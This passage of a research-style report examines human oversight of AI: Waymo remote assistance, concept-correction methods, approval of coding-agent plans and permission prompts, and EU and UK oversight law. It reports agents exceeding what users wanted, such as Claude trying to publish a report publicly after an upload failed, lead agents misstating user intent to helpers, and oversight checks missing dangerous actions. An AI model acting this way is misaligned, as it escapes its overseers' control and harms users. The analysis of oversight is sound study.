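The simple queue formula failed here because it assumes that requests are independent, and one power failure made many cars send the same request at once. Sharing agents across cities evens out random variation in requests, but it may not provide enough people for a large event of this kind. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) had already considered an emergency in which 147,000 vehicles needed remote drivers at once, and estimated that the United States had 19,072.

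Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, who led the drone experiment, said the event showed that remote operation needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during early deployment and is now adapting them to its larger fleet.

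Waymo's main remedy is to have the cars ask less often. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in such requests. Fewer requests are an improvement if the cars were already making the right choice and the agents were mostly confirming it. Waymo's account suggests they were, but the best evidence would be how often an agent told a car not to proceed.

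The same remedy could be dangerous elsewhere. If a hospital installs a new scanner and its diagnostic model suddenly refers many more images for review, the model may be making more mistakes. Reducing the referrals would then shorten the queue by letting more errors through. It would be safer to stop using the model on those images until somebody has tested it, as Waymo did when it suspended its service, but the hospital would need enough radiologists to read the images without it.

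Large events still cause trouble for driverless cars in San Francisco. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that gridlock involving Waymo vehicles on the Fourth of July led the mayor to call for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

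## Choosing which concepts and cases a person checks

The overseer in the last example checked 720 of 10,000 decisions at random, so she never saw most of the errors. Software can instead direct her to the cases most likely to be wrong and, within each case, to the values most likely to matter.

### Ranking the concepts in one case

In the original bird test, the program corrected concepts in random order. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared this with rules that rank the concepts separately for each image. The uncertainty rule starts with the values closest to 0.5. The contribution rule multiplies each value by how strongly the prediction responds to it, and starts with the largest result. The expected-change rule tries out both possible answers for each concept and gives it the score

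s_i = (1 − ĉ_i) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ_i · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉ_i is the encoder's probability that concept i is present, and ŷ is the current prediction. ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions after setting the concept to absent and present, respectively. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose the encoder of the toy knee model outputs probabilities instead of ones and zeros: 0.9 for a narrow joint, 0.7 for a spur and 0.5 for calcification. The score is −3 + 2(0.9) + 2(0.7) + 0.5 = 0.7, and the probability of severe disease is 0.67.

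| Concept | Encoder's value | Value × weight | Probability of severe disease if absent / present | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow joint | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.25 / 0.71 | 0.040 |
| Bone spur | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.33 / 0.79 | 0.094 |
| Calcification | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 / 0.77 | 0.027 |

The uncertainty rule picks calcification, although neither answer would take the probability below the 0.5 cut-off. The contribution rule picks the narrow joint, which the encoder has probably predicted correctly. The expected-change rule picks the spur, because there is a 30% chance that it is absent, which would reverse the decision.

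For k concepts, the expected-change rule runs the encoder once and the label predictor 2k + 2 times. That is eight label predictor runs for the three concepts here and 226 for the 112 bird attributes. The uncertainty rule runs each only once. Shin and colleagues found that random order can be better if computing takes long compared with a person's time, but they consider that situation unrealistic. Even at a millisecond per run, 226 runs take less than a quarter of a second.

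Halving the error on bird images took 43 corrections per image in random order but 12 when the most uncertain concepts came first. The advantage was smaller when the program corrected whole groups of related attributes (7 of the 28 groups instead of 11). On a set of skin images, the expected-change rule did best, but by a smaller margin. Correcting every concept there still left an error of about 29%, which changing the order of corrections can't reduce.

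These figures depend on somebody being able to answer every question. Shin and colleagues also tested the common practice of entering "absent" for a body part that the photograph doesn't show. They used only images for which the encoder had predicted every concept correctly, and the error still rose to more than seven times its original level. Ranking by uncertainty may often mean asking people about such hidden parts, so an editing screen needs a "can't tell" button that leaves the model's value in place.

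### Getting more from each correction

The expected-change rule evaluates concepts one at a time, but some errors depend on a combination of them. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) convert the predicted concepts to yes/no values and train a set of shallow decision trees to imitate the label predictor. Each path through a tree involves at most three concepts and raises or lowers the scores of the possible answers. For a new case, the software finds the paths that apply and ranks them by how much their effect varies between answers. A person then checks the concepts on the highest-ranked path.

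They tested this on bird photographs whose backgrounds differed from those in training. When the trees predicted the label, seven rounds of checks gave the same accuracy as 30 rounds with a linear formula, although one round can cover three concepts. The trees were less accurate before any checks (47.9% versus 51.8%).

Shen and colleagues also hand-labelled the concepts in some misclassified news articles and restaurant reviews. The tree-based ranking needed fewer rounds to correct the predictions than the alternatives, while a ranking based on the linear formula did worse than random order. For one review, the model predicted five stars instead of four because it relied on "customer expectations", which the review never mentioned. The trees put this concept in the first round, and correcting it fixed the rating.

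Correcting one concept can also improve the values of others, as in Park's latent class model. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds this ability to existing models with a small extra network. The network takes the current concept values, including any a person has corrected, and predicts the uncorrected ones again. The software keeps the person's values, uses the new predictions to choose which concept to ask about next, and passes the final values to the label predictor. The original model can stay unchanged, and the network learns from the same concept labels.

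Without realignment, a standard CBM needed 13 corrections per image to raise its accuracy on birds from about 68% to 90%. In some of Singhi and colleagues' tests, realignment cut the corrections needed to reach a target by more than 70%. The bird result benefits from the shared species labels, which make it easy to predict one attribute from another.

A model can also reuse a correction in later cases. In *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) store each correction with the encoder's representation of the image, a list of numbers. For each new image, the software finds the most similar stored mistake. If the distance between the two lists is below a threshold, it applies the stored correction automatically.

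In the bird test, the memory held corrections for the test photographs, and the model then saw altered versions of the same photographs, for example with blur or a colour shift. Accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1%. On the images where the software reused a correction, it rose from 5.0% to 88.7%. The software wrongly applied corrections to only 0.8% of the images that the model had classified correctly, but it missed 87% of the model's mistakes. Retraining the model on the same data raised overall accuracy more, to 74.7%. However, the memory works without retraining, and a user can inspect it and delete entries.

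### Deferring to an expert who makes mistakes

All these methods treat the person's answer as true. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, drop this assumption. Besides the usual labels, their method needs a record of an expert's own answers, including the wrong ones. The concept encoder can then either predict a concept or defer it to the expert, and the label predictor has the same choice about the final answer. During training, each wrong answer costs 1, whoever gives it, and each deferral costs an extra λ. The ideal system therefore defers a question only if

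P(expert is right) − P(model is right) > λ

Suppose λ is 0.1. The system should ask the radiologist about a spur if she is 90% likely to be right and the model is 70% likely. It should not ask her about calcification if she is 55% likely to be right and the model is 50% likely, although the uncertainty rule would start with calcification.

Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs with a concept list that could not separate some classes, such as deer and cats. When there was no penalty for deferring to a human, the system gave the final answer itself in about 82% of cases, and accuracy including the human answers was 98.4%. When the penalty was high, accuracy fell to 82.9%.

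On the bird task, the simulated expert always knew the species but made realistic mistakes about concepts. Unless the penalty for deferring was very small, the system left most species decisions to the model, and the option to defer concepts brought no clear gain. It did help in one example, where the system deferred five of the 112 concepts for a sparrow partly hidden by grass, and the expert's answers corrected the predicted species.

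The method relies on the expert performing as well in use as in the training record. A tired overseer, or one with a long queue, may make more mistakes than that record indicates. Pugnana and colleagues also gave concepts and final answers the same deferral cost, although they expect concepts to be easier to check.

### How much work the checks save

An overseer with many cases also has to decide how to divide her checks among them. Shin and colleagues found that letting a batch of images share a total number of corrections worked better than giving each image the same number. Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, use all the checks on cases where the model is unsure. If a skin model puts the probability of melanoma at 62% and the hospital requires 90% confidence, the model defers the case. The software then picks, from all deferred cases, the concept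 whose answer is likely to change a prediction most, and a person confirms or rejects it. If the new probability is high or low enough, the model can decide the case.

Skirzyński and colleagues used a similar rule to test how much work a model can take over. The task was their Sudoku check, with the 27 rows, columns and blocks as the concepts. The program generated 1,000 boards with handwritten digits, half of them valid. The researchers set the model's confidence threshold to reach 99% accuracy on the boards that it labelled. For deferred boards, a program supplied true concept values one at a time until the model could label the board or the checks ran out. They defined

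work saved = share of boards the model labels − average share of concepts checked per board

The table shows the standard CBM's results at the higher of two image resolutions, with standard errors over ten runs.

| Checks per deferred board | Boards labelled | Concepts checked | Work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0% | 79.8% ± 5.9 |
| Up to three | 84.0% | 2.1% | 81.9% ± 6.6 |
| Up to all 27 | 88.5% | 14.0% | 74.5% ± 11.9 |

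A few checks seem to save a little work, and checking everything seems to waste some, but the standard errors are larger than the gain from three checks. That gain was statistically significant for only two of the four model designs tested, and the standard CBM was not one of them. The comparison with a standard network is much clearer, because that network could label only 2.6% of the boards at the same accuracy target.

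Extra checks achieved little because the label predictor had learned an imperfect rule. Even when all 27 concept values were right, it gave invalid boards with two broken constraints an average probability of 0.89 of being valid. About 42% of the deferred boards would have stayed deferred no matter how many concepts the program checked. If the true rule were written in by hand, one confirmed violation would be enough to reject a board.

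At the lower resolution, where the digits were harder to read, work saved rose from 58.8% to 66.6% with up to three checks and stayed at 66.6% with all 27. Checks therefore seem to help more when the encoder is less reliable. The measure leaves out the time a person needs to open a board and find the right row, so it probably overstates the work saved by checking one or two concepts on each of many boards.

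### Errors the model is sure about

The main objection to these methods is that a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to the errors it makes with confidence. In the Sudoku experiment, nobody checked the boards that the model labelled immediately. If 8,000 of 10,000 boards were labelled this way and the model was 99% accurate on them, it would mislabel 80, and the overseer would see none of those.

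The expected-change rule has the same weakness, because it uses the encoder's own probabilities. If the encoder in the knee example assigns a 99% probability to a spur that isn't there, the spur's score falls from 0.094 to 0.005 and the spur moves from first place to last, even though removing it would still reverse the decision.

Steinmann and colleagues measured how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 50%. Confidence scored 84% on ordinary bird photographs. It scored 77% when a coloured patch revealed the species in the training photographs but was missing from the test photographs, and 66% on handwritten digits with misleading colours. A memory of earlier mistakes scored 85% and 83% on these two harder tests, but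 it relied on somebody having already found some of the mistakes.

Joren and colleagues can guarantee a minimum accuracy for the cases a model decides, but only if the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A new scanner could break this calibration without lowering the model's confidence. The model would then defer the same number of cases but make more errors.

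The overseer can also check a random sample of the cases that the model decided with confidence, so that every error has a chance of being in the sample, however sure the model was. Such audits find few errors for the time they take. In the Sudoku example, a full check of 200 of the 8,000 boards would find about two of the 80 errors. Fully checking one in 40 of the boards labelled with up to three checks would reduce the work saved by 2.1 percentage points, as much as those checks had added.

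Audits are therefore more useful for measuring the error rate than for fixing individual errors. If the overseer checks 300 random cases and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. At 30 seconds per case, this takes two and a half hours. But the estimate assumes that she notices every error. If she notices only a third, as participants in the sparrow study did with wrong concepts, she needs to check about 900 cases for the same confidence, which takes seven and a half hours.

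A random sample can also miss a problem in a small group. If a new scanner produces 2% of a hospital's images, a sample of 300 will contain only about six from that scanner. The hospital could take a separate sample for each scanner, but each would need to be almost as large as the original to give the same assurance.

Auditing unmarked values leaves less time for checking marked ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 concept values, 30 of the 100 values marked as uncertain were wrong, compared with 20 of the other 900. An overseer with time for 100 checks who moves ten of them from marked to unmarked values will find about three fewer errors among the marked values and 0.2 more among the unmarked ones. This small loss is worth accepting to learn whether the unmarked values are as reliable as the model's confidence suggests, especially after a change in equipment or patients.

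### When a reused correction spreads a mistake

When a method applies a person's correction to other concepts or cases, it also spreads any mistake in that correction. Realignment spreads the mistake only within one case, so a user who wrongly confirms that a bird has a black crown may also raise the predicted chance that it has a black throat. With a memory, the mistake can recur in every similar case until somebody deletes it.

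Steinmann and colleagues assume that people's corrections are right, and they warn that a malicious user could add wrong ones on purpose. An honest mistake would have the same effect. In a test on photographs of house numbers, the software reused stored corrections 7,809 times. If 5% of the stored corrections had been wrong and the software had reused them as often as the rest, about 390 images would have received a wrong value.

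Even an accurate correction does harm if the software applies it to a case that only looks similar. All the stored corrections in the house-number test were right, but the model still misclassified 39% of the images that received one, down from 60% before correction. In other tests, accuracy on corrected images fell as the memory grew, because more stored mistakes meant more chances of a false match. Lowering the distance threshold reduces false matches but doesn't help when the original correction was wrong.

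A hospital could require two radiologists to agree before the software reuses a correction. If each misjudges about 10% of yes/no findings and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1% of the time. If the same shadows mislead both, they will agree on a wrong answer more often. The software should therefore record which cases received each stored correction, so that the hospital can delete any correction an audit finds to be wrong and review every case it affected.

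## Reviewing the plans and actions of AI agents

An AI agent that books a trip or repairs a program takes many actions in a row, whereas a model that grades an X-ray makes one decision per case. The agent's overseer therefore has several chances to step in. She can edit the plan before the agent starts, approve or refuse individual actions, or interrupt the agent while it works.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system for web tasks. The agent first writes a plan as a list of steps in plain language. The user can rewrite any step, and the agent starts only when she accepts the plan. While it works, she can pause it, give new instructions or take over its browser. It also asks for her approval before actions it can't undo, such as a payment.

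An agent's plan is an editable intermediate representation, because changing one line can change everything the agent does afterwards. An approval prompt shows a single action and usually takes only a yes or a no. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old files from a shared folder. She can add to the plan that the agent must leave her colleagues' files alone. At a prompt, she can refuse one deletion, but refusing doesn't tell the agent what to do instead. Four of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI asked for a third option at approval prompts. She can also interrupt the agent with any instruction, but she has to be watching, and she can save only the files it hasn't yet deleted.

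### What people approve and refuse

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous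 command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

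Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it was arguing for fewer prompts. Parts of the design may also have understated how well people review prompts at work. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and some may have assumed that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. The fall in catches fits earlier research on vigilance, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who approved fastest from the start.

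When comparing how many bad actions different checks catch, we also need to count false alarms, since a check that blocked everything would catch every bad action. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

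Data from real use show the same pattern as the experiment but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

### Why people click through

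Approval prompts often give people too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that plans and previews of file changes show users the most information, while most prompts in real products show a raw command on one line. People may reject more plans partly because plans are easier to understand.

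A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions also start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The 97% covers only the prompts that still appear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving.

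Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant. Reading the finished code can't make up for this, because a command that copied a password to another server may leave no trace in the code.

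Among developers aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. People who use agents heavily may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. All these figures come from volunteers' self-reports.

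### What a rejected plan shows

The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, but not that they find the dangerous flaws in them. A developer may reject a plan because she prefers another method or forgot to mention a requirement. When people edited plans in Magentic-UI, they usually added personal preferences.

Developers give similar reasons for stepping in while an agent works. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or too complicated. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be rarer than the other problems, but the answers show that much of people's resistance has little to do with danger.

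Suppose five of 100 plans contain a dangerous step, and users reject 39 of the 100 for unrelated reasons. On average, they will reject about two of the five dangerous plans. The agent then revises the plan to meet the user's objection, which may leave the dangerous step in place. To measure how well people catch such steps, researchers would have to plant them in plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in prompts.

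### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

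Anthropic believes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for moments when they need to intervene. It had Claude work out the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and some of the results fit this interpretation. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. But users made 17% of the interruptions because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

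The rise in interruptions could even hide a fall in the number of times people stop the agent. A user who answers prompts can stop an action by refusing it, without interrupting anything. If a turn contains five prompts and she refuses each with a probability of 3%, she refuses at least one in

1 − 0.97⁵ = 14%

of turns. If she then switches to automatic approval, these refusals disappear, and four more interruptions per 100 turns don't replace them. The real number of prompts per turn will vary, and refusals probably cluster in certain turns, but the example shows why the interruption rate alone can't settle the question.

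The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some support to the less favourable reading. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often, and did not compensate with more safeguards. But Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Less intervention therefore needn't mean worse results, although better models could explain both changes.

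Both readings may be partly right. Experienced users could become better at redirecting an agent that is clearly making a mistake while checking individual actions less. Interrupting works well when a mistaken approach takes ten minutes to carry out, but a deletion can finish in a second. People may also stop watching during long turns. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. Anthropic's data measure how often people interrupt, but not how many harmful actions they stop in time.

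### When edits improve a plan and when they damage it

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 248 people each worked with an AI assistant on six simulated everyday tasks. One group could edit the assistant's plan, another could check and change each action as the assistant carried it out, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. The table compares the group with no control and the group that could only edit plans.

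| Task | Plan quality, original / edited | Correct results, original / edited |
|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2.0 / 2.3 | 0% / 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 / 2.9 | 78% / 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 / 2.7 | 44% / 36% |
| Set and change alarms | 5.0 / 4.3 | 95% / 75% |
| Book return flights | 5.0 / 4.6 | 98% / 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 / 4.7 | 6% / 3% |

When He and colleagues compared the pooled groups with plan editing to the pooled groups without it, they found a significant difference in correct results on only two tasks. Editing increased correct results on the currency task and reduced them on the alarm task.

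The original currency plan put both exchanges into one step, but the software turned each main step into exactly one action, so the second exchange never happened. Few people repaired the plan, even though a tutorial had explained this rule and splitting the step would have fixed the problem. The flaw was hard to see in a plan that otherwise read well. Between 80% and 89% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it to give the right outcome.

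In the alarm task, the original plan was already good, so editing could only leave it as it was or make it worse. Across all tasks, people made 394 deletions, 183 additions and 126 splits. Deleting a step also removed every detail under it, and some participants asked for an undo button.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old. A better model would probably write fewer flawed plans, so users would have fewer plans to fix and more good ones they could make worse. It might also detect a damaged plan and work around it. The participants had only just learned the plan format, and the researchers chose the tasks. He and colleagues also excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans, which makes editing look slightly better than it was.

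People probably have more to contribute when the task is their own. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a charger for her laptop. The agent plans to search Amazon, but she knows that only the manufacturer sells the official charger, so she changes the website in the plan. She only has to add a fact the agent lacked, not find a flaw in its logic.

A simulation by Mozannar and colleagues suggests how much such knowledge could help. On 162 test questions, their agent succeeded 30.3% of the time alone and 51.9% of the time with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written solution plan for each question. Like the oracle corrections in earlier sections, the simulated user drew on information that a real user might not have. The gain also doesn't measure plan editing alone, because the simulated user could help while the agent worked and supplied the final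 answer itself in 18% of the tasks.

In a study of Magentic-UI with 12 people, four said that it followed plans faithfully, while three were disappointed that it had not adopted their changes. The study had no comparison group without plan editing, so it can't show whether the edits improved the results.

### What a plan leaves out

An AI agent can fail even when its plan is good. In He and colleagues' experiment, the assistant failed in about a third of the 717 cases where the plan had the top rating. In nearly all of these failures, it got a detail of an action wrong or could not produce a valid action. In the Japan task, the plan was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Letting people check each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but letting them edit the plan did not help. Checking individual actions can therefore catch errors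 that are not in the plan, at least when there are few actions and people can understand them.

Some errors come from assumptions that an agent makes only after it has started. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) checked the results of the Magentic-UI sessions. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them got the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. A plan to "find the ticket prices and compare them" would not have revealed either assumption.

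Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 other people. With the new screen, those who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed (77% with the new screen and 73% without). When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 without it. The sample is very small, but the rise in confidence is worrying, because an overseer who feels sure has less reason to look again. In an earlier round of the research, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

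An agent may also improvise when a step fails. In an incident inside Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. Someone who had approved a plan to "upload the report" would not have agreed to this, but she could not have foreseen it from the plan.

Agents can also depart from the plan itself. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix software bugs. The standard plan told an agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code and then test the fix. The researchers scored each attempt with

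compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, and order is the share it first reached in the planned sequence. Fidelity starts at 1 and falls if the agent adds phases outside the plan. An agent that finds the code, fixes it and stops has covered two of the four phases in the right sequence and added none, so its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63.

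Compliance varied between the four models tested. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs. When the researchers deleted the test from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still carried it out in some attempts. When they moved the fix ahead of the test, Devstral-small often kept to the usual order. The plan influences the agent's actions but doesn't fully determine them, just as written reasoning may not determine a model's answer. An overseer who deletes a step therefore can't assume the agent will skip it.

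Departing from a plan is not always a mistake, and skipping a test may be sensible when a bug is easy. The plans in this study were also general instructions (the agent software's default plan and the researchers' variations on it), not plans that a user had edited for one case. But removing a phase from a plan could hurt performance more than giving the agent no plan at all, which is another reason to edit plans carefully.

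Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and improved results. Software can also ask the user to approve any change to the plan, as Magentic-UI does. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changing critical or security-sensitive code. However, each pause adds another prompt. A permission prompt also may not reveal that an agent has left the plan, because the agent can do more than the task requires while staying within its permissions.

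### Many agents at once

Approving a plan and then leaving the agent to work appeals most to people running several agents. Many of the Magentic-UI participants wanted to work this way, and one said that watching an agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". But some struggled to work out what an agent had done while they were away. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

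An overseer of many agents faces the same fan-out problem as a drone operator, because prompts add up quickly. If each of 20 agents asks for approval every five minutes, their overseer gets 240 prompts an hour, or one every 15 seconds, and reaches her fiftieth in under 13 minutes. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had seen that many prompts caught only about one dangerous command in 20.

Approving only the plans avoids this load, but an agent may pass parts of its work to other agents. If a lead agent gives each of five steps to a helper, and each helper splits its task into five more, the overseer's approved plan will not include the resulting 25 smaller steps. The lead agent may also misstate what the overseer wanted. Anthropic found that a check on the helper alone could treat every task as authorised, because the lead's instructions look like the user's own to a helper. Auto mode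 therefore checks each task when the lead agent hands it over and reviews the helper's actions when the results come back. A person could check the same handovers, but this would bring back many of the interruptions that approving a single plan was meant to avoid.

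## What the law asks of human oversight and who answers for errors

A company can save its overseers time by having them approve only its agents' plans or check only a sample of its model's decisions, but it may still have to satisfy a regulator. In Europe, the two most important sets of rules are the EU's AI Act and data-protection law, neither of which requires an editable layer. The AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, while data-protection law restricts important decisions about individuals that software makes alone.

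### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
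2. remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily (automation bias)
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities are exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

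A concept list can help with the third requirement if each value represents the concept it is named for. Editing alone may not meet the fourth, because a side channel can outweigh the overseer's correction and leave the decision unchanged. The overseer therefore also needs a way to override the decision directly.

The second requirement is only that overseers be aware of automation bias, although warnings and training don't reliably stop people from following wrong advice. Sterz and colleagues add that automation bias is one of many relevant biases, and that the list of requirements doesn't include understanding the system's input. That omission matters for concept lists because an overseer often has to look at the X-ray to discover that a listed finding is false.

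Article 14 also leaves "effective" undefined and sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), tests of compliance are likely to be complex, partly because it is hard to say when oversight is effective. Technical standards should fill in some of the detail, but Sterz and colleagues point out that following a standard creates only a presumption of compliance, so courts may have to settle the question.

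These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Garrigues. A tool that screens job applications would belong to the first group, and the knee X-ray model probably to the second.

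### The data-protection test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaking this rule. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has ended the violations and appealed the fine.

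In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a company can't avoid the rules on such decisions just by having somebody click "confirm". The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains this phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should check the decision before it takes effect, be able to influence the result, and have the authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

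These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough. The overseer in the earlier example checked 720 of 10,000 decisions a day. If the decisions significantly affected people, the 9,280 unchecked ones would count as solely automated under the draft. UK law allows many such decisions, but the organisation must provide safeguards, and stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

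The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment, found that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were making them. In one case study, a manager receives red, amber and green scores, reads the applications of "green" candidates, and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though she can see every candidate's answers and clicks the button herself. The same manager can therefore have real influence over only some of her decisions.

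The ICO's test is stricter than Article 14 in one respect, because it depends on what the overseer does in each case and not only on what the system enables her to do. But it doesn't require her to improve the decisions. Fourteen overseers who carefully checked all 10,000 decisions could pass the test while missing most of the errors and spoiling more decisions than they fixed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, uses a more demanding definition. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as "meaningful" only if it improves the quality of the decisions. This definition isn't legally binding, but it is closer to real control.

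### Two philosophical accounts

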